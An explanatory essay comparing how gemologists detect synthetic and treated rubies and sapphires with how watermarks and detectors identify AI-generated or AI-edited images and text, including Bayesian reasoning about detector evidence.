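# Judging Origin from Production Traces: Synthetic Gems, AI-Generated Content, and How Treatment Hides Both

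## Judging how a thing was made from the marks it carries

Gemologists and forensic examiners of digital media both try to determine how an object originated. A ruby may have grown in rock or in a crucible, and a picture may have come from a camera or a generative AI model, but the results can look the same. Examiners therefore look for production traces, which are features left by the way an object was made, and use them to infer its origin. They also have to account for later changes, because heating a ruby or editing a picture can remove these traces or add new ones.

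A synthetic ruby can look natural even under a microscope. The Tokyo laboratory of GIA, the Gemological Institute of America, received a ring whose owner wanted a report on the identity and origin of its vivid red stone, which weighed an estimated 2.14 carats (a carat is a fifth of a gram). Standard measurements confirmed that it was ruby. *Natural-Looking Inclusions in a Ramaura Synthetic Ruby* (Miura, 2024) reports that under the microscope the stone had milky clouds that looked natural, as well as wispy veils and tiny triangular cavities that seemed to hold flux, a molten solvent in which corundum, the mineral of ruby and sapphire, dissolves and from which it can regrow. Chemical analysis showed that the stone was synthetic. It contained far more lanthanum, platinum and lead than natural rubies do, and no detectable vanadium. Ramaura synthetic rubies grow in a platinum crucible from a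 flux that contains lead, and their makers deliberately add lanthanum to it. The natural-looking clouds were also patches rich in lanthanum and lead. Miura warned that a gemologist could mistake such a stone for a heated natural ruby.

A lot of money depends on that judgment. Heritage Auctions' *Burma Ruby, Diamond, Gold Ring* (2025) lists a $25,000 sale of a ring whose 2.39-carat ruby had a GIA report giving Burmese origin and no indications of heating, though the diamonds and gold account for some of the price. For synthetic sapphire, GIA's *Sapphire Series Part 4* gives retail prices under $5 a carat for most stones grown by flame fusion, in which powder drops through a flame onto a rising molten cap. Crystals grown from solution, such as flux-grown ones, cost up to about $900 a carat. At that upper price, a stone the size of the Tokyo ruby would cost about $1,900. According to ABA Journal's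 *Suit claims sapphire purchased by lawyer for $9,000*, a Delaware lawyer sued a jeweller after an appraisal indicated that his wife's pink sapphire was made in a laboratory and had been worth about $10 when he bought it.

It is legal in the United States to sell a synthetic ruby, as long as it is not sold as a mined one. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, explains how it applies the law on deceptive selling in its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018). Under the guides, only a mined stone should be called a "ruby" without qualification, and sellers of synthetic rubies should put a phrase such as "laboratory-created" directly before the word. Sellers must also disclose a treatment if it may not last, makes special care necessary or significantly affects the stone's value.

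The doubtful image is a photograph of Ro Khanna, a US congressman from California, and his father watching a football game, which Khanna posted on X on 28 November 2026. Viewers noticed garbled lettering and distorted family pictures in it, according to Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026). X users then attached a community note, quoted in Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note* (2026): "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Khanna answered that he had used AI only to blur family pictures for privacy, and posted a second version with those pictures blocked out. A fact-checker ran both versions through OpenAI's tool for Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). The tool found a watermark in the first version but not in the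 second. A watermark here is a hidden signal that a developer deliberately puts into content so that a matching detector can find it.

If a model invented the scene, Khanna deceived his followers about an afternoon with his father. If it only blurred a few pictures in the background, most people would find that harmless. The watermark is compatible with both. On the tool's own page, OpenAI offers to look for signals that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", a weaker claim than the one in the community note. The note's writers had some excuse, because OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) had presented the tool as a way to check whether the company's products *generated* an image. Sometimes a watermarked image does show an invented scene. In July 2026 the fact-checkers at Snopes found a watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch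 McConnell in a hospital bed, and the scene was false, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) recounts.

Gem laboratories face accusations too. Gübelin Gem Lab says someone submitted a synthetic ruby and then accused the laboratory of replacing a valuable natural ruby with it.

### Natural, synthetic, treated; human-made, AI-generated, AI-edited

A natural gem forms in the earth, while *What are Synthetic Gemstones?* (GIA, 2011) defines a synthetic gem as a man-made one that closely matches the natural material in chemistry, atomic structure, and response to light and wear. Red glass does not match ruby in these ways, so gemologists call it an imitation. GIA lists a refractive index of 1.762 to 1.770 and a specific gravity of about 4.00 for ruby. Measuring these properties distinguishes ruby from glass, but not natural ruby from synthetic, because both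 have the same values. Evidence of a ruby's origin has to come from its inclusions (anything enclosed in the crystal, such as a mineral grain, a gas bubble or trapped fluid), its growth lines or its trace chemistry.

A treated gem is one that someone altered after it formed, usually to improve its colour or apparent clarity. Treatment is separate from origin, so a stone can be both synthetic and treated. Shops sell diffusion-treated synthetic sapphires, for example. The term has limits, however, and under the Federal Trade Commission's guides, a seller may not describe gem material with any amount of lead-glass filler as a "treated ruby".

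For content, "human-made" means that a person wrote, drew or photographed it and no generative model supplied any part. "AI-generated" means that a model produced the whole, typically from a prompt. "AI-edited" means that a person made the thing and a model then changed part of it, as in Khanna's account of the photograph. These categories are less distinct than those for gems. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, gives the example of an essay that a student and a language model brainstorm together, and asks whether a detector could report how much came from each. Existing law and technology mostly don't separate the two contributions. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make outputs detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*), so the same label can cover both cases. Google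 told Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity that published *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, that its watermark cannot show whether AI created an image or only modified it.

AI editing, which adds marks of generation to something human-made, is easy to confuse with post-processing. Post-processing is any change someone makes to AI output after generation, such as compressing an image or paraphrasing a text. It is the closer counterpart of gem treatment, and it may weaken or remove the marks of generation.

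The AI cases, images and text, are useful to compare because they leave such different amounts of room for traces. An image can carry small imperfections that a program can detect but no viewer would see, whereas with text, as Srinivasan puts it, "what you read is all there is".

### Why finding a mark says more than missing it

A mark that only one process can make proves that the process took place. The standard example is the curved striae of flame-fusion ruby, fine growth lines that record the successive molten surfaces of the crystal. YourGemologist's *Flame Fusion Ruby* calls them diagnostic because natural ruby cannot grow that way. But the guide also says to search the stone from every possible direction, and a ring setting may hide some of those directions. A gemologist who sees no curved lines therefore learns little, because the stone could be natural, the lines could be out of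 view, or the stone could have grown in flux, which doesn't produce them.

OpenAI's *Content provenance* places the same kind of limits on the image tool's results. A result of "detected" is evidence of one specific signal, not a complete history of the file. A result of "not detected" doesn't prove that a human made the content, because someone may have stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, or the image may come from an older model or another company's model. By that standard, Lead Stories read a little too much into the missing watermark on the second Khanna photograph, taking it to indicate that OpenAI's tools had not processed the image. A second detector, from the company Hive, also rated AI content unlikely, which helps somewhat. The second picture itself, which shows the same scene with the family pictures plainly blocked out, probably supports Khanna's account more than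 either negative result does.

A positive finding can also be wrong because the detector misread the item. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google updated the tool after the investigation. A forger can also plant a mark, for instance to pass off human work as a model's. Srinivasan considers this less common than evasion, which seems right for most purposes, since people usually have more to gain from hiding AI use than from faking it.

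A mark that seems unique to one origin may also occur in things made another way. The gemological column *Micro-World* (2023) describes a flame-fusion ruby with dark red solid inclusions that resembled natural ones but may have been unmelted alumina powder. Curved striae and gas bubbles showed that the stone was synthetic. The clouds in the Tokyo ruby had the same weakness as evidence, since they looked natural but could also be produced artificially.

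### Four sources of evidence

Unintended marks, such as the flux in the Tokyo ruby and the garbled letters in the Khanna photograph, are production traces in the plainest sense. They serve no purpose, so a maker who learns about them can try to remove them.

Other marks are evidence of natural origin, such as minerals that a crystal enclosed as it grew in rock or, for a photograph, the faint noise pattern of a particular camera's sensor. If nearly every natural specimen has such marks, their absence can suggest that a specimen isn't natural. Rapaport reports that GGTL Laboratories received a necklace of 50 large rubies from a client who had been told they were natural and wanted to know their country of origin. Most of the stones resembled heated rubies at first glance, but none of their inclusions suggested a possible country, which the laboratory found highly unusual. The lack of such clues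 across 50 stones was much stronger evidence than it would have been in one, and the rubies proved to be synthetic.

Makers add other marks on purpose, such as the watermark in the Khanna image. The lanthanum in Ramaura rubies is a borderline case. The makers add it deliberately and it identifies the product, but Miura does not say they meant it as a signature.

A document about an object is only as good as its connection to that object. For gems, the documents are mostly laboratory reports. *Holiday shopping scams*, an article in the trade magazine Heera Zhaveraat, describes a blue stone whose weight, measurements, shape, cut and colour closely matched a GIA report for a natural sapphire. Its refractive index and density were also right for sapphire, but the microscope showed gas bubbles and curved striae, which are signs of a synthetic. For images, the equivalent is signed metadata, which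 records who issued the file and how it was made, and includes a cryptographic signature that lets software check the issuer. A screenshot can lose that record, so OpenAI also puts a watermark in the image itself.

Srinivasan sorts AI detection differently, into watermarks, provenance metadata, databases of everything a model has produced, and "post-hoc" detectors that look for patterns nobody planted. The metadata and databases are documents, and the patterns are unintended marks. All four methods look for signs of AI or records of origin, and none looks for physical evidence that a camera was there, which would be the counterpart to marks of natural origin.

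The word "fingerprint" causes confusion because the two fields use it differently. Gemologists use it for a healed-fracture inclusion, a partly healed crack that holds a pattern of tiny droplets. These inclusions don't identify anyone, and the synthetic rubies in the GGTL necklace had them. Image analysts use it for a model fingerprint, a statistical pattern shared by the outputs of one generative model. Srinivasan applies the word even more loosely, to watermarks.

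### How much a mark should change one's mind

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy, whether the detector is a program or a person with a microscope. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of synthetic items it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of natural or human-made items it wrongly flags. Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an item counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more synthetic items but also wrongly flags more natural or human-made ones.

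AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random synthetic item above a random natural one (counting ties as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still make too many false accusations at the threshold in use. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false-positive rate is good enough for many uses, including education.

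To judge a single item, one needs the likelihood ratio of the evidence $E$, which compares how often that evidence turns up under each origin:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid \text{synthetic})}{P(E \mid \text{natural})}$$

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each origin after seeing $E$. Dividing one by the other cancels the overall probability of $E$ and leaves a short rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR$$

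The prior odds are the odds that the item is synthetic before anyone examines it, and they depend on how common synthetics are where it came from. The likelihood ratio is TPR/FPR for a flag and (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) for a clean result.

Finding a mark can be stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose that 70% of synthetic stones and no natural stones show a certain mark. Finding it rules out natural origin. Failing to find it multiplies the odds of synthetic origin by only 0.3, so a stone that began at even odds still has a 23% chance of being synthetic. Now suppose that treatment hides the mark in half of the stones that had it. Only 35% of synthetic stones now show the mark, so the multiplier for a clean result rises to 0.65 and the chance that a clean stone is synthetic rises to 39%. A mark that survives treatment still rules out natural origin, but examiner mistakes can weaken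 that evidence. If one natural stone in 200 seems to show the mark, finding it in an untreated batch multiplies the odds of synthetic origin by 140, which is strong evidence but not proof.

The ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the pieces are independent once the origin is fixed, but often they aren't. The lead and the flux-filled cavities in the Tokyo ruby came from the same flux, so the lead adds less evidence once a gemologist has seen the cavities. Lead alone would also be weaker evidence than lanthanum, since some treaters fill natural rubies with lead glass.

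## Growth marks in synthetic and natural ruby

Curved growth lines show that a ruby is synthetic because natural corundum grows outward on flat faces, while flame-fusion corundum builds upward as a rounded cap of melt freezes. Small changes in composition preserve the shape of the growing surface inside the crystal, where a gemologist may still find it after the stone has been cut and polished.

### From powder to boule

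The French chemist Auguste Verneuil developed flame fusion in the late nineteenth century, so gemologists also call it the Verneuil process. It starts with a fine powder of alumina, the aluminium oxide that makes up corundum, plus a little chromium to make it red. A hammer taps the container, and the powder falls with a stream of oxygen into an oxygen-hydrogen flame at about 2,200 °C, according to LibreTexts' *Flame Fusion*. It collects on a ceramic rod as a small starter mass. The operator then slows the hammer, adjusts the gases and lowers the rod at a steady rate to keep the top of the growing crystal in the hottest part of the flame. The finished crystal, or boule, can be about 100 millimetres long and 20 across, and takes ten hours to reach that length if it grows 10 millimetres an hour.

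New crystal forms only at the top, where the powder melts into the cap and freezes onto the solid below. *Dangerous Curves* (2005), from Lotus Gemology, a Bangkok laboratory that specializes in ruby and sapphire, explains how this produces the curved lines. Growth begins with a tiny molten droplet, and each later layer takes the shape of the cap's upper surface, so the layers stack like upturned bowls. They do not surround a common centre as tree rings do, though many people make that comparison.

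The growth layers are visible because each differs slightly from the next in structure and composition. The temperature drops steeply between the growing crystal and the uncontrolled air around it, so the crystal solidifies under stress, before its elements can spread out evenly. In synthetic ruby the differences appear as sharp, narrow striae, while most synthetic sapphires show broader bands with blurred edges.

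Gas bubbles come from a flame with too much oxygen, which burns too hot and makes the cap boil in places. As the crystal freezes, it traps the gas. Because the boiling happens at the cap, the bubbles usually lie in layers that follow the curved striae. Some are stretched, generally at right angles to the striae and with their heads toward the top of the boule. A stretched bubble in a cut stone therefore shows which way the boule grew, and so where to look for striae.

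A boule holds so much stress that makers split it lengthwise before cutting gems from the halves. This stress can also leave Plato lines in the crystal, which are sets of fine straight lines that cross at 60° or 120° and become visible between crossed polarizers. Lotus Gemology's *A Sapphire's Secret* (2017) describes them as twinning, in which thin slabs of the crystal have mirrored orientations. Some mineralogists instead explain them as glide planes, along which parts of the stressed crystal slipped past each other, but gemologists examine the stone the same way under either explanation.

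### Straight zones, and why striae can vanish

When a crystal grows slowly, new material settles on its flat faces in layers parallel to each face. If the supply of chromium or iron changes, the colour changes too, leaving a band parallel to the face. The band turns a corner where two faces meet, so natural rubies have straight or angular zones. A boule grows too fast, and its surface is too rounded, for flat faces to control its layers.

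The curved lines are invisible when viewed straight down the length of a boule, partly because the layers are stacked like bowls. From directly above, every line of sight passes through the whole stack, so the small differences between layers average out. From another angle, one line of sight may run along a darker layer while its neighbour runs along a paler one, which makes the contrast visible. Lotus Gemology recommends a view slightly oblique to the boule's length. This presumably works because the layers bend most sharply near the outer edge, where a slightly tilted line of sight can run along them.

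A cut stone has no label showing which way the boule stood, so the gemologist has to keep turning it.

### Crystals from flux, hot water and a melt

Flux growth takes far longer than flame fusion. According to Gemdat's *Flux-Grown Ruby*, makers generally keep the flux at over 1,200 °C for three to twelve months. Crystals that grow this slowly have flat faces, so their growth zones are straight or angular. Lotus Gemology's *Con-juring Ruby* (2025) warns that these zones can look identical to those of natural ruby. Straight zoning is therefore evidence against flame fusion, but it does not prove that a stone is natural.

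The better evidence is material that the crystal trapped from its surroundings. *The Gemstone Inclusion Library* (Kuehn and Read, 1996) lists white globules and mesh-like patterns of flux residue in rubies made by Chatham, along with silvery platinum platelets that may be hexagonal, triangular, rectangular or spiky. The platinum comes from the crucible. These platelets are about the best evidence of flux growth, but many flux rubies have none. For example, nobody has reported platinum inclusions in synthetic rubies from another maker, Kashan. Their flux appears as frosty white "icicles" and as streams of fine droplets that gemologists call "rain".

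A client sent Lotus Gemology a 17.86-carat stone as a heated ruby from Mozambique, but it was a Kashan-type synthetic that someone had heated. In this stone, those droplets looked like rutile silk (fine needles of titanium oxide common in natural corundum) that heat had partly dissolved. The stone looked heated, as the client had said, but its particles and crystals were wrong for a ruby from Mozambique, so the gemologists compared it with reference samples.

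A finished Douros synthetic ruby can retain little evidence of its origin. Two brothers in Piraeus, Greece, introduced the material in January 1993, growing the crystals from a lead-based flux in furnaces they had built. Hanni, Schmetzer and Bernhardt (1994) examined 12 of the brothers' crystals and 10 cut stones. The easiest mark to recognize was a coarse yellow lump of flux with a network of fine cracks and one or more rounded bubbles. Most of these lumps lay near the surface of the crystal, which enclosed them late in its growth. Many crystals also had a thin, nearly colourless outer layer, which formed when chromium was running low.

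Cutting made the Douros rubies difficult to identify even without treatment, because cutters generally remove the outside of a crystal, and with it much of this evidence. None of the cut stones had the colourless layer or any platinum platelets, large flux inclusions were fairly rare, and many stones seemed free of distinctive inclusions even at 40 times magnification. Others contained veils of tiny droplets like those in heated natural rubies. A few kept part of an umbrella-shaped growth zone, but Hanni and colleagues expected that stones from the middle of a crystal might lack even that.

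In hydrothermal growth, corundum dissolves in hot, pressurized water inside a sealed vessel and crystallizes again on a seed plate, a thin slice of existing crystal. In *Some Diagnostic Features of Russian Hydrothermal Synthetic Rubies and Sapphires*, Schmetzer and Peretti (1999) studied 83 Russian samples and found that the crystals consist of long, thin microcrystals, each 0.05 to 0.5 millimetres across and tilted very slightly relative to its neighbours. The boundaries between them look like nearly parallel lines from the side, while the differently coloured microcrystals form a zigzag (chevron) or mosaic pattern when viewed from the end.

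Schmetzer and Peretti advise finding the parallel lines first, then turning the stone to look along them. Almost all the strongly coloured stones showed a zigzag or mosaic pattern in that position, which they consider sufficient proof of synthetic origin without any chemical test. In other positions, the same stone may show only a swirling texture that could be mistaken for natural growth. The method failed for very pale blue stones and yellow ones.

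If a cut stone contains part of the seed plate, a boundary separates the plate from the newer growth, generally with tiny copper-bearing particles alongside. The copper comes from the wires that hold the plate, the vessel's seals or chemicals in the solution. Some crystals also had extra growth boundaries, although the maker normally grew each crystal in a single run. Schmetzer and Peretti attribute these unintended boundaries to brief fluctuations in the factory's power supply.

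In Czochralski pulling, the maker touches a seed to a bath of molten alumina and draws it slowly upward, so that the melt freezes onto the lower end. Pulled crystals often contain almost no inclusions. A short checklist on a gemology blog, *Czochralski (Pulling) Process* (2021), lists extremely fine curved lines, gas bubbles and faint wisps that resemble smoke or rain as features to look for. The lines are curved because the melt freezes along a curved surface, as it does in flame fusion. They show that a stone grew from a melt, but a gemologist needs other evidence to tell pulling from flame fusion. If the lines are too fine to see, a clean pulled ruby may show no sign of its origin under a microscope.

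### The order of examination

An examination usually begins with a loupe, a hand lens that magnifies ten times. It can reveal cracks, larger bubbles and coarse flux, but growth lines do not always show at that magnification. The International Gem Society also points out that their curvature can be very slight.

A microscope adds magnification and better control of the light. Darkfield lighting enters the stone from the sides, and inclusions look bright against a dark background. Brightfield lighting comes from behind the stone. Both can reveal curved lines, and a white diffusing filter under the stone makes the blurred bands of synthetic sapphire easier to see.

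The facets of a cut gem still make growth marks hard to see because they bend and reflect light. Gemologists therefore immerse the stone in a liquid that bends light almost as much as corundum does, such as methylene iodide, which makes the facets nearly disappear. Zandi (2019), in *Paraíba-Like Synthetic Sapphire*, used immersion and diffused light to find curved colour bands in two neon blue-green stones.

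To look for Plato lines, a gemologist places the stone between two polarizing filters set at right angles, which block all light unless something between them changes its polarization. Corundum normally does, except along its optic axis, the one direction in which it does not split light into two rays. Looking along that axis removes most of this effect and makes disturbed planes easier to see. Zandi found Plato lines in both blue-green stones this way, and ranks Plato lines and curved colour bands as the two most important signs of flame-fusion sapphire in standard testing.

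Ultraviolet imaging can show curved layers that are not visible in ordinary light. Short-wave ultraviolet makes the crystal glow, and layers that differ in composition may glow differently. Curved structure is often visible this way even in colourless synthetic sapphire. Laboratories can photograph the glow under magnification with instruments such as the DiamondView. *Curved Banding in Flame-Fusion Synthetic Sapphires* (Hughes, 2019) shows easily visible curved bands in a blue stone under a similar system.

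Laboratories sometimes change this order. When Lotus Gemology received a parcel of 11 light yellow sapphires, it started with an ultraviolet lamp, which is quick to use on many stones. Ten glowed a similar yellow to orange, but one was noticeably redder. That stone also lacked the weak iron lines that most of the others showed in a spectroscope, although those lines are easy to miss, so their absence alone would prove little. Under the microscope it was almost clean, with a few bright dots near its lower point that were so small they could have been crystals, particles or bubbles. The examiners immersed it between crossed polarizers and saw rainbow-coloured lines that at first looked like natural angular zoning. Turning the stone showed that they were Plato lines. The sapphire was a flame-fusion synthetic, and the dots were gas bubbles.

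### Marks that prove an origin and marks that can mislead

Gas bubbles need the most care because their meaning depends on where they lie. Bubbles layered along curved lines in the body of the crystal are consistent with flame fusion. Bubbles in a crack may have formed much later, because treaters fill cracks in rubies with molten glass, which can trap gas. GIA (2024) found flattened bubbles in the fractures of an 8.63-carat ruby, where X-ray tests also detected a lot of lead. A gemologist who took bubbles like these as a sign of flame fusion could misidentify a natural ruby as synthetic.

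A synthetic ruby can also be mistaken for a natural one. GIA (2021) described a glass-filled ruby with no inclusions that indicated its origin. The flattened bubbles in its fractures were in the glass, so they were evidence only of treatment. Under short-wave ultraviolet, the ruby had a chalky glow, as heated natural rubies often do, and the glow and the filled cracks made any curved growth lines very hard to see. The DiamondView's stronger light revealed curved lines, which showed that the ruby was synthetic.

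Some features suggest natural origin because they usually form after a crystal has finished growing. Hennebois, Herreweghe and colleagues (2022) describe a 15.84-carat purplish blue stone with twinning planes and Rose channels, which are hollow tubes that form where twinned slabs cross. Gemologists often see both features in natural corundum and rarely in synthetic. But pressure can produce twinning in any finished crystal, natural or synthetic. This stone was a flame-fusion synthetic, with curved growth lines visible under the DiamondView. Hennebois and colleagues concluded that twinning and Rose channels cannot establish natural origin on their own.

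Chow and Sit (2019) described an even more convincing imitation, a 14.36-carat pink-orange stone with small tubes, a twinning plane, and large fractures containing orange stains and partly crystallized foreign material. Foreign material can enter any crack that reaches the surface. Indistinct Plato lines and a slight curve in the twinning plane made them suspicious, and ultraviolet imaging then showed a strong curved band. The band counted for more than the natural-looking features because it could only have formed while the crystal was growing.

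Rutile needles don't prove that a ruby is natural either. Makers of synthetic star rubies add titanium to the powder and reheat the finished crystal to form needles that reflect light in the shape of a star. A gemologist needs to check how the needles are arranged and what else the stone contains before treating them as evidence of natural origin.

Clear curved striae and the hydrothermal mosaic are much stronger evidence than a healed-fracture inclusion, because both come from the way the whole crystal grew. Platinum platelets are also strong evidence, because the metal came from the maker's equipment. GIA (2021) noted that the healed-fracture inclusions in one flux-grown ruby could pass for natural ones, but the same stone also had platinum prisms and platelets, which showed it was synthetic.

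### Two processes in one crystal

GIA's laboratory in Carlsbad, California, examined a rough red crystal of 249.78 carats (about 50 grams) that contained both curved striae and healed fractures with flux in them. Neither flame fusion nor flux growth alone explains both features, because flame fusion produces curved striae but uses no flux, while flux growth explains the healed fractures but not the striae.

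The positions of the marks explained the combination. At one end of the crystal, the gemologists saw a boundary between a core and an outer layer that only partly covered it. The core, half of a split boule, had grown by flame fusion. Someone had then used it as a seed and grown more ruby over it from a flux. The flux inclusions reached only a few millimetres into the crystal and lay entirely in this overgrowth. Chemical analysis supported this, finding molybdenum only in areas with the outer layer.

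A dark greyish zone ran along the join. When a maker puts a seed into hot flux, the seed's surface melts back slightly and becomes uneven, so the first new layers do not match the old crystal perfectly. GIA's gemologists thought the zone was probably blue, coloured by paired titanium and iron atoms, and looked grey through the red of the ruby. The join is a production trace that shows the order of events as well as the methods.

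A gem cut entirely from the core would have looked like an ordinary flame-fusion ruby. A gem cut across the join could have kept both sets of marks. Cutters generally remove the seed, but GIA (2014) found one in a 1.18-carat cut ruby. Part of that stone had the zigzag pattern of hydrothermal growth, and other parts had the metallic platelets and whitish residue of flux growth. Several flux-filled healed fractures extended from the flux-grown part into the hydrothermal part. The gemologists inferred that the hydrothermal crystal came first and served as the seed.

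A seed can also be natural. National Jeweler's *GIA Finds Synthetic Ruby Layer on Natural Gemstones* (2018) describes two oval red gems in which synthetic ruby covered nearly colourless natural corundum. A gemologist who examined only the middle of such a stone could find marks of natural growth and wrongly conclude that the ruby was natural, when its red colour came from the synthetic layer.

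## How treatment disguises gems and how it is detected

A treater can disguise a synthetic ruby by heating it to weaken the curved striae that reveal its origin, or by using hot flux to add healed-fracture inclusions, which buyers associate with natural stones. Some stones show both effects, perhaps because a treater who wanted only to fade the striae healed the cracks by accident.

### How heat fades striae

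When a flame-fusion crystal is hot enough, atoms of the colouring elements diffuse from layers where they are plentiful into layers where they are scarce, and the striae fade. Nassau (1981) wrote in *Heat Treating Ruby and Sapphire* that this takes many days at 1,600 °C or more. Treaters in Bangkok were reportedly doing this to blue flame-fusion sapphires.

The spacing of the layers makes a big difference. As a simplification, suppose that the concentration of a colouring element rises and falls across the layers in a regular wave, with a distance $\lambda$ between peaks. If the wave starts with height $A_0$, its height after time $t$ is

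$$A(t) = A_0\,e^{-4\pi^2 Dt/\lambda^2}$$

where $D$ measures how fast the element diffuses and rises steeply with temperature. Layers twice as far apart take four times as long to fade by the same proportion. Nassau makes a similar point by comparing striae with rutile silk. Titanium diffuses slowly, but it has to move only a few micrometres for silk to form or dissolve, which takes a day or so. The layers in a flame-fusion crystal are much coarser, so removing nearly all trace of them would take extremely long heating. Nassau did not know whether complete removal was possible, because defects in the crystal might prevent it. A treater doesn't need complete removal, though, only striae too faint for a gemologist to see.

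The same heating relieves stress in the crystal, which makes Plato lines harder to see. But Nassau thought that heat probably could not remove gas bubbles, which makes sense because evening out the colouring elements does not fill them.

### How a crack becomes a "fingerprint"

A crystal growing by flame fusion has no liquid around it to heal cracks, so a healed-fracture inclusion used to be good evidence that a stone was not made that way. From about 1980, however, flame-fusion rubies and sapphires with such inclusions appeared in the trade. Some buyers mistook them for natural stones, and others for flux-grown synthetics, which cost more than flame-fusion ones.

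*Induced Fingerprints* (Koivula, 1983) describes healing in three steps. First, the crystal cracks and the surrounding fluid rushes into the gap. Next, if the fluid can dissolve the crystal, material leaves the flat and raised parts of the crack's walls and settles in the hollows. Pillars of new crystal join the two walls, confining the remaining fluid to a network of fine tubes. Finally, the tubes pinch off into the separate droplets of the finished fingerprint. Healing happens spontaneously because the crack's added surface raises the crystal's energy, and healing lowers it. Koivula adds that anyone can watch this with a kitchen stove and a large salt crystal. A chilled crystal plunged into a hot, concentrated solution of the same salt cracks and begins to heal almost at once.

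This process does not depend on where the crystal grew, so Koivula expected a cracked flame-fusion ruby to heal in flux. He heated three slabs and plunged them into cold water, which cracked them badly, a technique gemologists call quench-crackling. He then tried a different method on each slab.

Thomas Chatham, who made synthetic gems in San Francisco, kept one slab in a flux-growth furnace for 42 days. New ruby grew over it, increasing its thickness from 3.0 to 7.6 millimetres. After a colleague at GIA faceted the crystal, Koivula studied it and found that all the fractures had healed into fingerprint patterns. The curved striae of the original slab remained, and one photograph shows them beside a new inclusion.

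The other methods did much worse. Koivula repeatedly melted part of the second slab with a jeweller's torch to see whether heat alone could produce something similar. A few inclusions looked slightly like fingerprints, but new cracks, large gas bubbles and cloudy patches made the slab useless as a gem. He heated the third slab and dropped it into molten acetanilide, an organic compound that melts at 114 °C. The compound entered the cracks and crystallized in branching patterns that looked nothing like fingerprints. Koivula warned, though, that they could mislead a gemologist who took branching crystals as a sign of natural origin.

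Koivula tested only one slab per method, but one success was enough to show that flux could heal cracks in flame-fusion ruby. Richard Hughes, in *Fluxed Up*, credits W. F. Eppler with healing such cracks earlier, in 1959, using the hot, pressurized water of a hydrothermal vessel. Koivula's experiment was closer to what treaters were probably doing. He doubted that the stones in the trade came from a carefully controlled furnace like Chatham's. Treaters in Thailand and Sri Lanka were heating synthetic stones to fade their curved banding, and they commonly used borax, which acts as a flux for corundum. If borax reached a crack, it could heal it whether or not the treater intended that.

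The striae probably survived because Chatham's furnace was not hot enough to fade them. Koivula does not give the furnace's temperature, but makers can grow ruby from flux at a little over 1,200 °C, far below the temperature Nassau gives for fading striae. A treater who heals cracks at a moderate temperature therefore adds natural-looking inclusions without removing the striae, which are the best evidence that the stone is synthetic.

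Koivula advised gemologists to be suspicious when healed fractures that reach the surface are the only features they can easily see, and then to look for curved colour zones in diffused light and in immersion. An otherwise flawless stone deserves the most suspicion, because crystals pulled from a melt often have no inclusions of their own that would be inconsistent with the ones a treater adds.

### What the treatment leaves behind

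Quench-crackling leaves a distinctive pattern of fractures. Price (2025) describes a colourless 12.65-carat synthetic sapphire that looked like a tourmaline or a poor-quality emerald after quench-crackling and dyeing. Its fractures formed a web with even spacing and depth, unlike natural cracks.

Flux also leaves metals in the stone. Schmetzer and Schupp (1994) report molybdenum, lead or both in flame-fusion rubies treated by the makers Chatham and Lechleitner. They usually found tungsten, lead or both in those treated by a third maker, Knischka. Chatham and Knischka said they had healed cracks mainly to study crystal growth, but some of the treated stones reached the trade, and Lechleitner sold considerable quantities.

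Since 1989, Schmetzer and Schupp had also come across about 60 synthetic rubies with a different pattern. Thin walls of whitish to colourless flux ran through each stone in a continuous honeycomb. Many of these rubies, most of them set in jewellery, were labelled or sold as natural stones from Afghanistan. They examined 20 with standard instruments and sent two for chemical analysis, which found lead and calcium in the honeycomb but no aluminium.

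The missing aluminium may explain the pattern. Treaters usually dissolve aluminium oxide in the flux first, which supplies material to heal the cracks. Flux without it could fill a crack without breaking up into droplets. Schmetzer and Schupp also considered that the stones had spent too little time in the flux, or that the treatment was entirely new. They were not certain how the rubies had grown. After a long search they found extremely weak curved striae near the edge of the larger analysed stone (9.93 carats), but that stone might have been a pulled crystal rather than a flame-fusion one.

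The honeycomb generally resembled nothing in natural ruby, and a gemologist could recognize it with a hand lens. Stones with this pattern sold anyway, which suggests that many buyers did not look closely or did not know what to look for. Shane McClure of GIA made a similar comment about a later wave of flux-healed flame-fusion rubies, which sellers offered as heated natural stones in sizes up to 52 carats. He told the jewellery trade magazine JCK, for *GIA Lab Sees a New-Old Ruby Challenge*, that they were not difficult to identify, "not if you are looking for it."

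Flux in a crack is evidence of treatment, not of synthetic origin. Treaters use it on natural rubies too, especially those from Mong Hsu in Myanmar, which are nearly always full of cracks when mined. As the flux cools, dissolved corundum crystallizes on the walls of each crack and closes it with what Hughes calls essentially synthetic ruby. A natural ruby can therefore contain microscopic amounts of synthetic ruby, along with pockets of solid flux.

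Treaters can also reduce this evidence. Hughes points out that the better a fracture heals, the less residue may remain in it, and acid dissolves the flux glass at the surface without harming the ruby. The acid cannot reach flux sealed inside the stone.

### Marks that fail together

A gemologist who checks for several marks has a better chance of catching a disguised stone, but the benefit depends on whether one treatment can hide them all. Suppose that heating hides the striae in 40% of synthetic stones and the Plato lines in 40%. If the two effects were independent, both marks would be missing in only 16%. If the same long heating always hides both, they are missing together in 40%, and the second test adds nothing. A gas bubble or a trace of flux is more useful as a second mark because it doesn't disappear for the same reason.

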